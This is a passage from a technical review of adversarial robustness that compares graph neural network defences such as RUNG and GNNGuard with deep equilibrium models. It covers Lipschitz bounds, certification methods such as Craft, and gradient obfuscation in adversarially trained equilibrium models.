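On Citeseer, RUNG's advantage appears only at large attack budgets. RUNG-$\ell_1$ was more accurate than RUNG without an attack (80.0% against 77.3%) and under local attacks with budgets of 20% and 50%. The two tied at 100%, and RUNG was well ahead at 200% (61.3% against 26.0%). The perceptron's accuracy was 69.3% throughout.

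### Other attacks and a larger graph

RUNG also did well when the attack came before training. With 40% of the edges changed, it reached 64.6% accuracy on Cora-ML, compared with 58.6% for SoftMedian and 48.7% for an ordinary graph convolutional network. On Citeseer, the figures were 69.7%, 51.2% and 37.9%. At the smallest budget, 5%, RUNG was about one percentage point less accurate than RUNG-$\ell_1$ on Cora-ML.

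On the citation network of about 170,000 papers, the gradient for all possible edges at once takes too much memory, so the attack used PR-BCD. After it changed 10% of the edges, RUNG was 61.2% accurate, SoftMedian 50.1% and the ordinary network 41.8%. On the clean graph, RUNG was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network, at 70.2% against 71.9%.

The weakest result came from an attack that added new nodes to Citeseer instead of rewiring existing ones. The attacker could add 100 nodes with up to 200 links each. RUNG's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 51.1%, which was still 12 points better than SoftMedian's. But new nodes cannot affect a perceptron, which reached 67.7% in the other global tests on Citeseer. An attacker who adds nodes can choose their features as well as their links, and so does not have to search the graph for suitable neighbours within the threshold.

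### Does RUNG simply fall back on the node's own features?

At the largest attack budgets, RUNG is about as accurate as the perceptron on Cora-ML, under both local attacks (69.3% against 72.6%) and global attacks (65.1% against 65.0%). A simple explanation is that RUNG has cut most of the edges, leaving mainly each node's own features. RUNG would still be useful in that case, because a user gets the benefit of the graph when there is no attack and loses little when there is one. But it would not be extracting reliable information from a heavily attacked graph.

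The local results fit this explanation. The update returns the perceptron's output when every neighbour lies beyond the threshold. RUNG's accuracy hardly changes between the 100% and 200% budgets, as expected if further false edges had no effect.

The global results fit less well. With 20% of the edges changed, RUNG was 71.8% accurate, almost seven points above the perceptron, so the remaining edges still improved its accuracy. Training RUNG on attacked graphs raised its accuracy with 40% of the edges changed from 65.1% to 69.1%.

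Hou and colleagues also tried many combinations of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ on Cora at budgets of 50% and 60%. Accuracy exceeded 70% with $\gamma$ near 0.5 and $\lambda$ near 0.1, which ties nodes only weakly to their own features. A separate group of settings with $\lambda$ near 4 also did well, but there the node's own features dominate and the network behaves much like a perceptron. The first group did better, so RUNG can apparently still use the graph at these budgets. The 70% figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of many settings compared under the attack itself.

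The fallback explanation is therefore plausible for single nodes under heavy attack, but incomplete for attacks on the whole graph. It clearly does not fit the injected nodes, because a network that had fallen back on its perceptron would have kept more than 51.1%. The explanation could be tested directly by counting how many edges at each attacked node still have weight, and checking how often RUNG and its own perceptron make the same prediction.

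### Neighbours that look similar

An attacker who knows about the threshold has to choose neighbours within it. Hou and colleagues measured the distance between the nodes joined by each edge that the attacks changed, and found that attacks on RUNG concentrated on edges with small distances. Attacks designed for RUNG were strong when transferred to other robust models, such as SoftMedian, but weak against undefended ones. Their weak effect on undefended models makes sense because similar neighbours shift a mean only slightly.

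Similar neighbours may also do less damage in general. In *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, Wang (2025) linked correctly classified papers in Citeseer to the paper from another class that was most similar according to a trained graph network. Adding 678 such links, an increase of about 15%, lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from 68.4% to 66.2%. In the adaptive attacks by Hou and colleagues, changing 10% of Citeseer's edges lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by almost 14 points. Wang's attack did not optimise the links beyond choosing similar papers, so it probably understates the damage similar neighbours can do. Removing the 20% of edges that Wang's method scored as least robust raised accuracy after the attack only to 66.3%.

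An attacker might also combine near and distant neighbours. In the example with $\gamma=5$, a false neighbour at 7.5 has no weight while the node is at 2, but gains some once nearer false neighbours have moved the node to 3. A gradient attack may miss such combinations because an edge with no weight has no gradient. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues changed GNNGuard's cut-off during the search. Hou and colleagues do not describe doing so for RUNG.

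The RUNG paper also tested attacks computed on other models. If any had harmed RUNG more than the adaptive attack computed on RUNG itself, that would have been a sign of misleading gradients, but none did. For example, RUNG kept 77.9% accuracy under a 40% global attack transferred from an ordinary graph convolutional network, compared with 65.1% under the adaptive attack. This makes it less likely that misleading gradients badly weakened the adaptive attack, but does not rule out a stronger attack designed around the threshold.

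### Choosing the threshold

A small $\gamma$ removes more false edges, but also more genuine ones. Hou and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5, looking for the most robust setting that lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and used $\gamma=3$ at all budgets in the reported tests. A value near 0.5 would have worked better for global attacks of 20% to 40%, while at small budgets a low threshold tended to do more harm than good. The best choice therefore depends on the attack's strength, which a user cannot know in advance.

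RUNG also allows larger feature differences between well-connected nodes, because it divides each node's features by $\sqrt{d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the node's number of links, before comparing them. If two linked nodes both have $d$ links, their unscaled features can differ by up to $\gamma\sqrt d$ before the edge loses its weight. With $\gamma=3$, that limit is 6 for nodes with 4 links and 30 for nodes with 100.

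Reweighting edges by distance makes sense only if the distances remain comparable from layer to layer. RUNG applies its trained weights before any aggregation, so the later layers only smooth the result. When Hou and colleagues put the same reweighting inside an ordinary graph convolutional network, where each layer also multiplies by a weight matrix, accuracy on Cora under a global attack with a 40% budget fell from 65.1% to 56.5%. Distances in successive layers were much less correlated in such a network, so an edge that looked suspicious in the first layer could look harmless in the second.

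### Tests by other researchers

In the 2026 benchmark, where the attacks mostly came from substitute models, RUNG did worse than GNNGuard. Ngo and colleagues found that changing one edge after training flipped 18.6% of RUNG's targets on both Cora and Citeseer, averaged over seven attacks, compared with 7.4% on Cora and 3.9% on Citeseer for GNNGuard. They rank RUNG second among the defences on citation networks in one part of the paper and GRAND second in another. With one changed edge, GRAND did slightly better than RUNG on Cora and slightly worse on Citeseer.

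Hou and colleagues found the opposite order under adaptive attack, where GNNGuard kept 14.0% accuracy at the 100% local budget and RUNG kept 70.7%. This supports the suspicion that GNNGuard did well in the benchmark partly because the attacks were not designed for it. But Ngo and colleagues also gave RUNG two to four layers instead of ten, and chose its settings for accuracy on clean data, not for robustness. Hou and colleagues had found that more layers helped, although three to five already worked reasonably well.

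RUNG was slow to train in the benchmark. It took 131 seconds on Cora, compared with 1.9 seconds for GNNGuard, and more than an hour on Pubmed, where the full evaluation exceeded the resource limit. In theory, the computation per layer grows with graph size at the same rate as in an ordinary graph convolutional network, but a constant factor can still be large.

*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) used RUNG as a baseline for a competing method. After Metattack changed 5% of the edges in Cora, RUNG was 75.5% accurate, GNNGuard 74.3%, and the new method 80.6%. This budget barely tests RUNG's main strength, which is its robustness when the attacker can make many changes. The attack was also unusually harmful to the ordinary graph convolutional network, which fell to 55.3%. In the poisoning tests by Hou and colleagues, the same network was still 74.9% accurate after a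 5% change to Cora-ML.

Heterophilous graphs remain difficult because a distance threshold may remove many of their genuine neighbours. Hou and colleagues tested mainly homophilous graphs and left heterophilous ones for future work. Ngo and colleagues tested RUNG on two heterophilous Wikipedia networks and found that changing one edge after training flipped only 1.7% of targets on Squirrel and 1.3% on Chameleon. RUNG may have resisted these changes by ignoring most edges, as GNNGuard did on Chameleon. It probably still used some edges, since changing one before training flipped 13.6% of targets on Squirrel and 12.3% on Chameleon.

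## How far a fixed point moves when the input changes

RUNG gives distant neighbours no weight, but an equilibrium model for images has no neighbours to leave out. The whole image $x$ enters the equation $z^*=f(z^*,x)$, so a defence has to limit how far the solution $z^*$ moves when $x$ changes.

Iterating toward the fixed point removes disturbances to the state, but not the effect of changes to the input. In the earlier example, $f(z,x)=0.5z+x$ with $x=1$, the fixed point is 2. If something pushes the state to 3, the next states are 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, and the disturbance dies out.

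An attacker, however, changes the input. If $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the fixed point moves from 2 to 2.2, and more solver iterations only bring the state closer to 2.2.

### The sensitivity formula

Implicit differentiation, which training uses to compute gradients, also shows how far the fixed point moves. Differentiating both sides of the fixed-point equation with respect to the input yields

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\frac{dz^*}{dx}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

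Solving for the derivative of the fixed point gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx}=\left(I-\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The factor $\partial f/\partial x$ is the direct effect of the input on one application of the layer, and the inverse matrix is the effect of feedback. If repeated multiplication by $J = \partial f/\partial z$ shrinks every vector to zero, the inverse equals $I+J+J^2+\dots$. In that case, a disturbance to the state enters once and then shrinks, while a changed input enters again at every iteration and its contributions add up.

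Iterating $f(z,x)=0.9z+x$ on $z$ converges for every input $x$ and every starting state, because each iteration removes 10% of the remaining error. The fixed point is 10 when $x=1$ and 11 when $x=1.1$. Despite the convergence, any change in the input moves the fixed point ten times as far, because $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$.

With $f(z,x)=-0.9z+x$, the error shrinks at the same rate, but the contributions alternate in sign and add up to only 0.53, so the speed of convergence does not determine the sensitivity.

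### Four separate properties

Papers on equilibrium models use words such as "stable" and "well-posed" for several different properties: a fixed point exists for every input, the fixed point is unique, the solver converges to it, and it moves only a little when the input changes. Only the last property directly limits an attack. Models with a single unit show that a model can have some of these properties without the others.

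| Layer $f(z,x)$ | Fixed points | Repeating the layer | Shift when $x$ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(2z+x,\,0)$ | none at $x=1$, two at $x=-1$ | diverges at $x=1$ | not defined at $x=1$ |
| $0.9z+x$ | one | converges | 1 |
| $-0.9z+x$ | one | converges | 0.05 |
| $-4z+x$ | one | diverges | 0.02 |

The last layer is the least sensitive of the four, but applying it repeatedly does not converge. A solver that mixes 90% of the old state with 10% of the layer's output has the update $0.5z+0.1x$, which does converge to the layer's fixed point, $x/5$. Convergence therefore depends on the solver as well as the layer.

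### LyaDEQ and the stability of the state

In *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed LyaDEQ, a defence based on the idea that a stable fixed point resists attack. They treat $F(z)=f(z,x)-z$ as the velocity of the state $z$. An equilibrium is Lyapunov-stable if every state that starts close enough to it stays close. One can prove this by finding a function $V$ that is smallest at the equilibrium and keeps falling as the state moves, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

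LyaDEQ learns $V$ together with the rest of the network. It requires $V$ to fall at a rate of at least $cV$, where $c$ is a constant, and corrects the velocity wherever this fails:

$$\hat F=F-\nabla V\,\frac{\max\left(0,\ \nabla V^\top F+cV\right)}{\|\nabla V\|^2}.$$

The theorem behind this design concerns different starting states for the same input. It does not limit how far the equilibrium moves when an attacker changes the input $x$. The attacker cannot change the starting state, because the solver starts from zero for every image. The image also passes through a feature extractor before it reaches the equilibrium layer. For colour images, this extractor is an ordinary 20-layer network with no limit on its sensitivity, so it could amplify the attack before any stabilisation takes place.

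The printed formula for $V$ is smallest at $z=0$ for every input, so a system that followed the rule for long enough would drive every image to the same state. The classifier presumably receives a corrected state from before this happens.

Chu and colleagues tested LyaDEQ with PGD and a similar gradient attack. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD for two $\ell_\infty$ budgets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

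| Dataset | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, 8/255 | LyaDEQ, clean | LyaDEQ, 2/255 | LyaDEQ, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0 | 45.2 | 96.6 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
| SVHN | 95.4 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 11.1 | 87.9 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 | 3.1 | 61.3 | 21.9 | 19.6 |

These experiments measure accuracy after a change to the input, so they test for low sensitivity. The Lyapunov theorem covers whether a disturbed state returns to the fixed point. LyaDEQ may well be less sensitive than the ordinary model, but the theorem does not explain why, and the paper gives neither a sensitivity bound nor a certificate.

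The size of the gain is also uncertain. On CIFAR-10, an attack budget of 2/255 lowers LyaDEQ's accuracy by 43 points, but a budget of 8/255 lowers it by only one point more. It is more likely that the attack failed to use the larger budget than that the model is insensitive to the attack's size, which is what Chu and colleagues conclude. The attack also seems weak because an undefended 56-layer network kept 36.6% accuracy in the same test at 8/255, whereas the ordinary equilibrium model that Yang and colleagues attacked in ten steps kept none.

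LyaDEQ ends with a layer meant to push the fixed points of different classes apart. On MNIST, removing this layer lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 50.4% to 23.2%, well below the ordinary model, so stabilising the state was not enough on that dataset, even against this attack. On CIFAR-10, removing the layer raised accuracy slightly, to 46.1%.

### Monotone networks

Other designs limit the sensitivity itself. They use a simple layer,

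$$z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b),$$

and compute the class scores as a linear function of $z$. The slope of the nonlinear function $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Winston and Kolter introduced the monotone equilibrium network in 2020. Its weights must satisfy

$$v^\top(I-W)v\ \ge\ m\|v\|^2\quad\text{for every vector }v,$$

with some $m>0$. The condition ensures that exactly one fixed point exists and that suitable solvers find it. Training does not have to check it. Setting $W=(1-m)I-P^\top P+Q-Q^\top$ satisfies the condition for any matrices $P$ and $Q$, so training can adjust these freely.

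The condition also limits sensitivity. Suppose two inputs differ by $\Delta x$ and their fixed points by $\Delta z$. The values entering $\sigma$ then differ by $W\Delta z+U\Delta x$. Since the slope of $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1,

$$\Delta z^\top(W\Delta z+U\Delta x)\ \ge\ \|\Delta z\|^2.$$

Moving the term with $W$ to the right gives $\Delta z^\top U\Delta x\ge\Delta z^\top(I-W)\Delta z\ge m\|\Delta z\|^2$, and therefore

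$$\|\Delta z\|\ \le\ \frac{\|U\|_2}{m}\,\|\Delta x\|.$$

Chen, Magron and colleagues credit this Lipschitz bound to Pabbaraju and colleagues. For the layer $0.9z+x$, $m$ is 0.1 and the bound is 10, which equals the amplification found above. A monotone network with a unique fixed point and a reliable solver can therefore still be very sensitive to its input if $m$ is small or $U$ is large.

If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the class scores, an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower the top score by at most $L\varepsilon$ and raise another by at most $L\varepsilon$. The prediction is therefore certified safe if the gap between the two highest scores exceeds $2L\varepsilon$.

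For an MNIST network with 87 hidden units, Chen, Magron and colleagues obtained $L=4.80$ from the simple formula. A half-hour optimisation lowered this only to 4.67. The simple bound certified 91 of 100 test images for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, but none for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. One reason is that the bound holds for $\ell_2$ distance, and converting it for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on 784 pixels multiplies it by $\sqrt{784}=28$.

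### Choosing the Lipschitz constant in advance

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, let the designer choose the constant before training. If $C$ holds the output weights and $\gamma$ is the chosen constant, they require some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries for which

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda-\frac1\gamma C^\top C-\frac1\gamma\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda$$

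is positive definite, meaning that $v^\top Mv>0$ for this matrix $M$ and every nonzero vector $v$. The network then has exactly one fixed point for every input, and its scores never change by more than $\gamma$ times the change in the input, both in $\ell_2$ distance. With one hidden unit and with $U$ and $C$ equal to 1, the condition reduces to $1-W>1/\gamma$. Choosing $\gamma=5$ keeps the feedback weight below 0.8.

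The matrix $\Lambda$ gives each hidden unit its own scale, which allows weights that the monotone condition rules out. Suppose one unit receives three times the value of a second unit, which receives only the input. This network has one fixed point, because we can compute the second unit and then the first. It fails the monotone condition but satisfies the condition of Revay and colleagues for a large enough $\gamma$.

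They also found a formula that builds $W$ from unrestricted matrices, so training takes about as long as for a monotone network (14.8 seconds per pass through MNIST, against 14.4). The table gives percentage accuracy on MNIST under a single-step gradient attack with an $\ell_2$ budget. The observed constant is the largest amplification an attack found.

| Network | Observed constant | Clean | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
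|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 239 | 97.9 | 51.3 | 22.1 |
| Monotone | 7.75 | 98.0 | 44.2 | 11.4 |
| $\gamma=5$ | 2.91 | 98.2 | 53.6 | 4.6 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 0.87 | 97.6 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| $\gamma=0.2$ | 0.18 | 92.6 | 85.6 | 57.4 |

Setting $\gamma=1$ barely reduces clean accuracy and greatly improves robustness at the smaller budget. The observed constant is also close to the guaranteed one, so the guarantee is close to tight. At $\gamma=0.2$ the network becomes more robust to large changes but loses five points of clean accuracy.

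The unconstrained network withstands the attack better than the monotone one, although its observed constant is about thirty times larger. This may be because the unconstrained network is extremely sensitive only near a few inputs, or because a single gradient step misses the most harmful changes. A stronger attack could lower all the accuracies in the table, but the guaranteed constants would remain valid.

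On SVHN, a convolutional version with $\gamma=2$ was 77.3% accurate, compared with 80.5% for a monotone network. At a budget of 10, its accuracy fell to 44%, compared with 28% for the monotone network.

### NEMON and changes to every pixel

Attacks on images usually have an $\ell_\infty$ budget, for which $\ell_2$ bounds are crude. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, therefore built their network, NEMON, on $\ell_\infty$ distance from the start. In its simplest form, the condition on the weights is

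$$\mu=\max_i\Big(w_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}|w_{ij}|\Big)<1.$$

For each unit, the weight of its own feedback plus the absolute weights from all other units must stay below 1. The fixed point is then unique and, in $\ell_\infty$ distance, moves by at most

$$\frac{\|U\|_\infty}{1-\max(\mu,0)}$$

times the change in the input. Here $\|U\|_\infty$ is the largest total of absolute weights from the pixels to any one unit.

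The NEMON condition counts a unit's feedback to itself with its sign, so it allows strong negative feedback. An earlier design by El Ghaoui and colleagues excludes such networks because it limits the total absolute size of the weights in each row. A layer like $-4z+x$ meets the NEMON condition even though applying it repeatedly diverges. Jafarpour and colleagues find its fixed point by averaging the old state with the layer's output, as in the one-unit example, and they prove that this converges if the output's share of the average is small enough.

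The sensitivity bound can also be added to the training loss as a penalty. On MNIST, even a weak penalty reduced the bound about a hundredfold, but networks with weak penalties were less robust to a single-step gradient attack than the network trained without a penalty. Only penalties several hundred times stronger improved robustness, and they somewhat reduced accuracy on clean inputs. A smaller bound gives a stronger guarantee only if the gaps between class scores do not shrink along with it.

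Part of the trouble came from a direct connection between the pixels and the scores, which bypasses the fixed point. When Jafarpour and colleagues removed this connection and tightened the limit on $\mu$ from 0.95 to 0.05, a weak penalty improved robustness considerably with little loss of clean accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced both robustness and clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, NEMON kept 39% accuracy under the single-step attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, compared with 35% for a monotone network. At a budget of 0.15, a version of NEMON with the penalty kept 29%, compared with 24%, but its clean accuracy was only 66%.

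### Bounds for one image at a time

A Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs, including the most sensitive. A certificate for a single image has to cover only the changes that the attacker may make to that image, so it can be much tighter.

The cheapest approach computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit. Take $z=-0.5z+x$, with $x$ anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The true fixed points, $x/1.5$, lie between 0.60 and 0.73. In interval arithmetic, the upper limit depends on the lower limit and vice versa:

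$$u=-0.5\,l+1.1,\qquad l=-0.5\,u+0.9.$$

The solution is an interval from 0.47 to 0.87, three times as wide as the true range. The calculation allows the $z$ on the right to differ from the $z$ on the left, so negative feedback widens the interval instead of narrowing it. With a weight of $-4$, the interval would grow without limit.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) reports that interval bounds took only 0.38 seconds per image on the 87-unit MNIST network but certified no images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05.

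Wei and Kolter adapted the monotone layer to interval bounds and called the result IBP-MonDEQ. Chu and colleagues tested it under PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy was 94.6% on MNIST, far higher than LyaDEQ's, but only 23.6% on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.3%, seven points below the ordinary model's. Its certified accuracy may be lower than its accuracy under PGD.

Chen, Magron and colleagues keep the exact relation between units by writing ReLU as polynomial conditions. The statement $y=\max(x,0)$ is equivalent to

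$$y(y-x)=0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\ge 0.$$

The method rewrites the whole fixed-point equation as a system of quadratic conditions. Finding the largest amount by which a wrong class could outscore the correct one under these conditions is intractable in general, so the method instead solves a semidefinite program, an easier optimisation problem whose answer is never smaller than the true maximum. If the answer is negative for all nine wrong digits, the method certifies the prediction.

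Two variants take less computation per image. The first encloses all possible outputs in an ellipsoid, which takes 500 seconds per image, less than half as long as the full method. It certified 92% of images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 but none at 0.05. The second computes a single Lipschitz constant directly for $\ell_\infty$ distance. The constant takes 1,500 seconds to compute and can be reused for every image, but it certified only 24% of images at 0.01.

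### Following the solver with sets

The verifier Craft, from Müller and colleagues, applies the solver to a whole set of states at once. It adapts abstract interpretation, a technique for proving that a program behaves correctly on every permitted input. Standard abstract interpretation covers every state a program passes through in a loop. For an equilibrium model only the final state matters, so Craft leaves out the others and gets a much smaller set.

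The example $z=0.5z+x$, with $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, shows how this works:

1. Start from the fixed point of the clean input, 2, and enlarge it to a set, say from 1.5 to 2.5.
2. Apply the solver to every state in the set and every permitted input. The result runs from 1.65 to 2.35.
3. Check whether the new set lies inside the old one. Here it does, so it must contain the fixed points for all permitted inputs, because a solver that starts inside can never leave and must eventually converge.
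4. Apply the solver again to tighten the set. The next one runs from 1.73 to 2.28, and further steps approach the true range of 1.8 to 2.2.
5. Certify the prediction if the correct class has the highest score for every state in the set.

Without the enlargement in step 1, the sets in this example would start from the single point 2, grow towards the true range from inside, and never pass the check in step 3. On the 87-unit network, Craft without enlargement passed the check for only 50 of 100 images and certified 9, while the full version certified 30.

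With many units, the shape of the set also matters. Plain boxes are too loose, and checking whether one more precise shape lies inside another takes too long. Craft adds a tilted box to an ordinary one, which keeps the most important relations between units and makes the check fast.

Müller and colleagues ran Craft and the full semialgebraic method on the same 87-unit network and the first 100 MNIST test images. The table shows how many images each method certified and its average time per correctly classified image.

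| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Correct under PGD | Certified, semialgebraic | Time | Certified, Craft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 1,388 s | 99 | 1.4 s |
| 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 1,187 s | 98 | 2.7 s |
| 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 600 s | 30 | 15.8 s |
| 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 388 s | 5 | 14.5 s |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 214 s | 0 | 9.8 s |

Craft was 22 to almost 1,000 times faster and never certified fewer images. At budgets up to 0.02, it left no image undecided. At 0.05, the attack used with Craft also found more errors than the one Chen, Magron and colleagues used, lowering accuracy to 75% instead of 82%. Together with Craft's certificates, these extra errors reduced the number of undecided images from 58 to 45.

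Both methods certify the exact fixed point, but a real solver stops slightly short of it. In a monotone network, the solver converges to the only fixed point, so more iterations can make this difference as small as needed.

### The cost in expressiveness and scale

Craft also works on larger networks. On MNIST, it certified 68 of 100 images at a budget of 0.05 for a convolutional network with 648 hidden units, in 22 seconds each. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 2/255:

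| CIFAR-10 network | Correct, clean | Correct under PGD | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 200 units | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 s |
| Convolutional, 800 units | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 s |

For the convolutional network, certification leaves only three images undecided, so it has little room to improve. Most of the remaining weakness is in the network itself, which misclassifies 45 of the 100 images before any attack.

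Semidefinite programs become impractical at smaller network sizes, because the matrix in the full semialgebraic method has a row for every pixel and every hidden unit. Chen, Magron and colleagues did not go beyond small MNIST networks. Problems with few inputs are easier. Craft certified the advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance network over 82.8% of the relevant range of positions and headings by dividing that range into small regions.

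The certified networks are also very small, so it is hard to tell how much the constraints themselves reduce accuracy. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) gives some indication by constraining a larger model, an image classifier with 10 million parameters that processes each image at four resolutions. The paper replaces the model's normalisation step, limits the convolution weights, reduces the slope of ReLU and turns several sums into weighted averages. These changes control a constant $L$, which limits how strongly the layer responds to a change in its state. If $L<1$, the layer has exactly one fixed point, and applying the layer repeatedly converges to it.

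| CIFAR-10 model | Training speed | Solver steps per test image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1× | 18.0 | 93.2% |
| $L=14.43$ | 1.28× | 15.5 | 93.7% |
| $L=1.0$ | 3.33× | 4.8 | 91.4% |
| $L=0.03$ | 4.75× | 2.0 | 90.5% |

Sato and Iiduka built the model for speed, not robustness, and their main experiments include no attacks. Their constant, $L$, limits only how strongly the layer responds to its state, not how strongly it responds to the input image. By the sensitivity formula, the fixed point can move by up to $K/(1-L)$ times the input change, where $K$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to the image. With $L=0.03$, feedback adds at most about 3% to this movement, but if $K$ were 50, the bound would still be almost 52 times the input change.

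At $L=0.03$, the model also behaves much like an ordinary network without feedback, because applying the layer once, starting from zero, gives a result within 3% of the fixed point.

Guaranteeing convergence lowers this model's accuracy by less than three points, so a constraint on feedback does not by itself explain why the certified CIFAR-10 networks classify only 55% to 63% of clean images correctly. Their small size and simple design probably matter more. Certifying a model with 10 million parameters would require either a bound on how much a change in the pixels can change the scores through the whole network, or a method that uses only the model's predictions, such as voting over noisy copies of the image.

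## Equilibrium models that only appear robust, and adversarial training

Certification methods do not yet scale to large equilibrium models, so researchers estimate the robustness of these models by attacking them. Ten steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model from 92.53% to 0%. Stopping the solver after two iterations did not help. The model then classified 82.6% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones.

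Robustness became harder to measure once the models were trained to resist attacks. Adversarial training attacks the current model at every training step and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. One of the resulting models looked almost immune to PGD but was very weak. PGD had failed because of gradient obfuscation, which means that the gradients it follows were misleading.

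### A gradient for a point the solver never reached

An equilibrium model computes its prediction and its gradient separately. The forward solver runs for a limited number of iterations, eight in most of these experiments. The backward calculation does not use those iterations and applies the sensitivity formula only to the final state. The formula requires that state to satisfy $z=f(z,x)$, so it gives the wrong gradient if the solver has not converged.

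The fixed point of $f(z,x)=-2z+x$ is $x/3$, which rises by 1/3 when $x$ rises by 1. But simple iteration from zero gives $x$, $-x$, $3x$, $-5x$ and so on, reaching $-85x$ after eight steps, so the model's actual output falls by 85. If the output is the score of the correct class, an attacker who uses the gradient of the fixed point will raise the score while trying to lower it.

Something similar seems to have happened in the clearest case Yang and colleagues found. They trained a model using this formula, with eight forward and seven backward iterations. At every iteration, the gap between $z$ and $f(z,x)$ was more than 75% of the size of $f(z,x)$, so the solver stayed far from a fixed point.

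| Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps | Fixed-point formula | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Fixed-point formula | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps | Unrolling | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Unrolling | 36.39% |
| Square | None needed | 5.95% |

The standard attack made the model slightly more accurate, and running it for a hundred times as many steps did not make it more effective. Unrolling estimates the gradient differently, by applying the layer a few more times after the solver stops and differentiating through those extra steps as in an ordinary network. The Square attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake.

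An attacker normally learns far more from gradients than from trial and error, so if Square beats PGD by 30 points or more, the gradients are probably misleading.

The wrong gradients probably harmed training too. Adversarial training used them to generate altered images, so the model may have trained mostly on harmless changes. Yang and colleagues also kept the version of each model that did best on a development set under the kind of attack used in training. When the gradients are unreliable, this can favour the version whose gradients are least useful to the attack.

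### Getting the solver to converge

Allowing 18 forward and 20 backward iterations solved the convergence problem. The model then kept 39.9% accuracy under PGD and 47.2% under Square, so the gradient attack was again the stronger. Allowing 50 iterations in each direction also worked, but slowed training from 28.3 to 5.3 images per second.

Training with the unrolled gradient worked better. Eight forward iterations were then enough to reduce the relative gap between $z$ and $f(z,x)$ to 0.04. Training was also faster, at 35.4 images per second, and the model kept 42.7% accuracy under PGD and 45.3% under Square.

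A penalty on strong feedback did not restore convergence, even at eight times its usual weight. A hard limit on feedback, such as the constant $L<1$ that Sato and Iiduka impose, would restore it, because the solver would then approach the fixed point that the formula requires.

### Attacking intermediate states

Some sources of obfuscation remain even when the solver converges. In the model trained with 50 iterations, the final state classified 36.7% of attacked images correctly, while the best intermediate state classified 73.9% correctly. This intermediate state was also more accurate than the final state on clean images, at 87.0%, so stopping the solver early looked like an excellent defence.

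An early state might be more robust because the altered image enters the calculation again at every iteration, so the early state has had less time to accumulate the distortion. But the attack had used gradients from the final state, so it had not targeted the early one. When Yang and colleagues targeted the intermediate states, accuracy at the early state fell to 12.4%.

They estimated the gradients at these states in two ways. One is to start unrolling from an intermediate state $z_n$ instead of the final one. With $\hat z_0=z_n$, each extra step mixes the current state with the layer's output,

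$$\hat z_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\hat z_t+\lambda f(\hat z_t,x),$$

and the attack differentiates through these steps. The other way updates a gradient estimate alongside the forward solver. It reuses the approximate inverse matrix that Broyden's method already keeps, so every state comes with its own estimate. An attack can use the estimate from one state or average them all.

The intermediate states can also serve as a defence. Early exit passes one of them to the classifier, while averaging passes the mean of all the states. Neither needs extra memory. The table shows percentage accuracy for the model trained with unrolled gradients, under PGD attacks that also use unrolled gradients.

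| State used for the prediction | Clean | Gradient from final state | Gradient from one intermediate state | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 78.0 | 42.7 | 62.2 | 51.5 |
| Early | 79.6 | 51.9 | 29.4 | 34.2 |
| Average of all | 79.7 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 47.1 |

Each defence does worst against the attack aimed at the states it uses, much as graph defences did worst against attacks designed for them. Early exit looks best under the standard attack but is the weakest of the three once the attacker adapts. Averaging is the strongest, and its lowest accuracy is 47.1%.

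### Why the lowest figure matters

An attacker can try every method and use whichever works, so the lowest measured accuracy is the closest to the model's true accuracy under attack. Even that may be too high, because Yang and colleagues took the minimum over whole test runs, while an attacker can choose a different method for each image. If two attacks each leave half of the images correctly classified, but not the same half, fewer than half are classified correctly under both.

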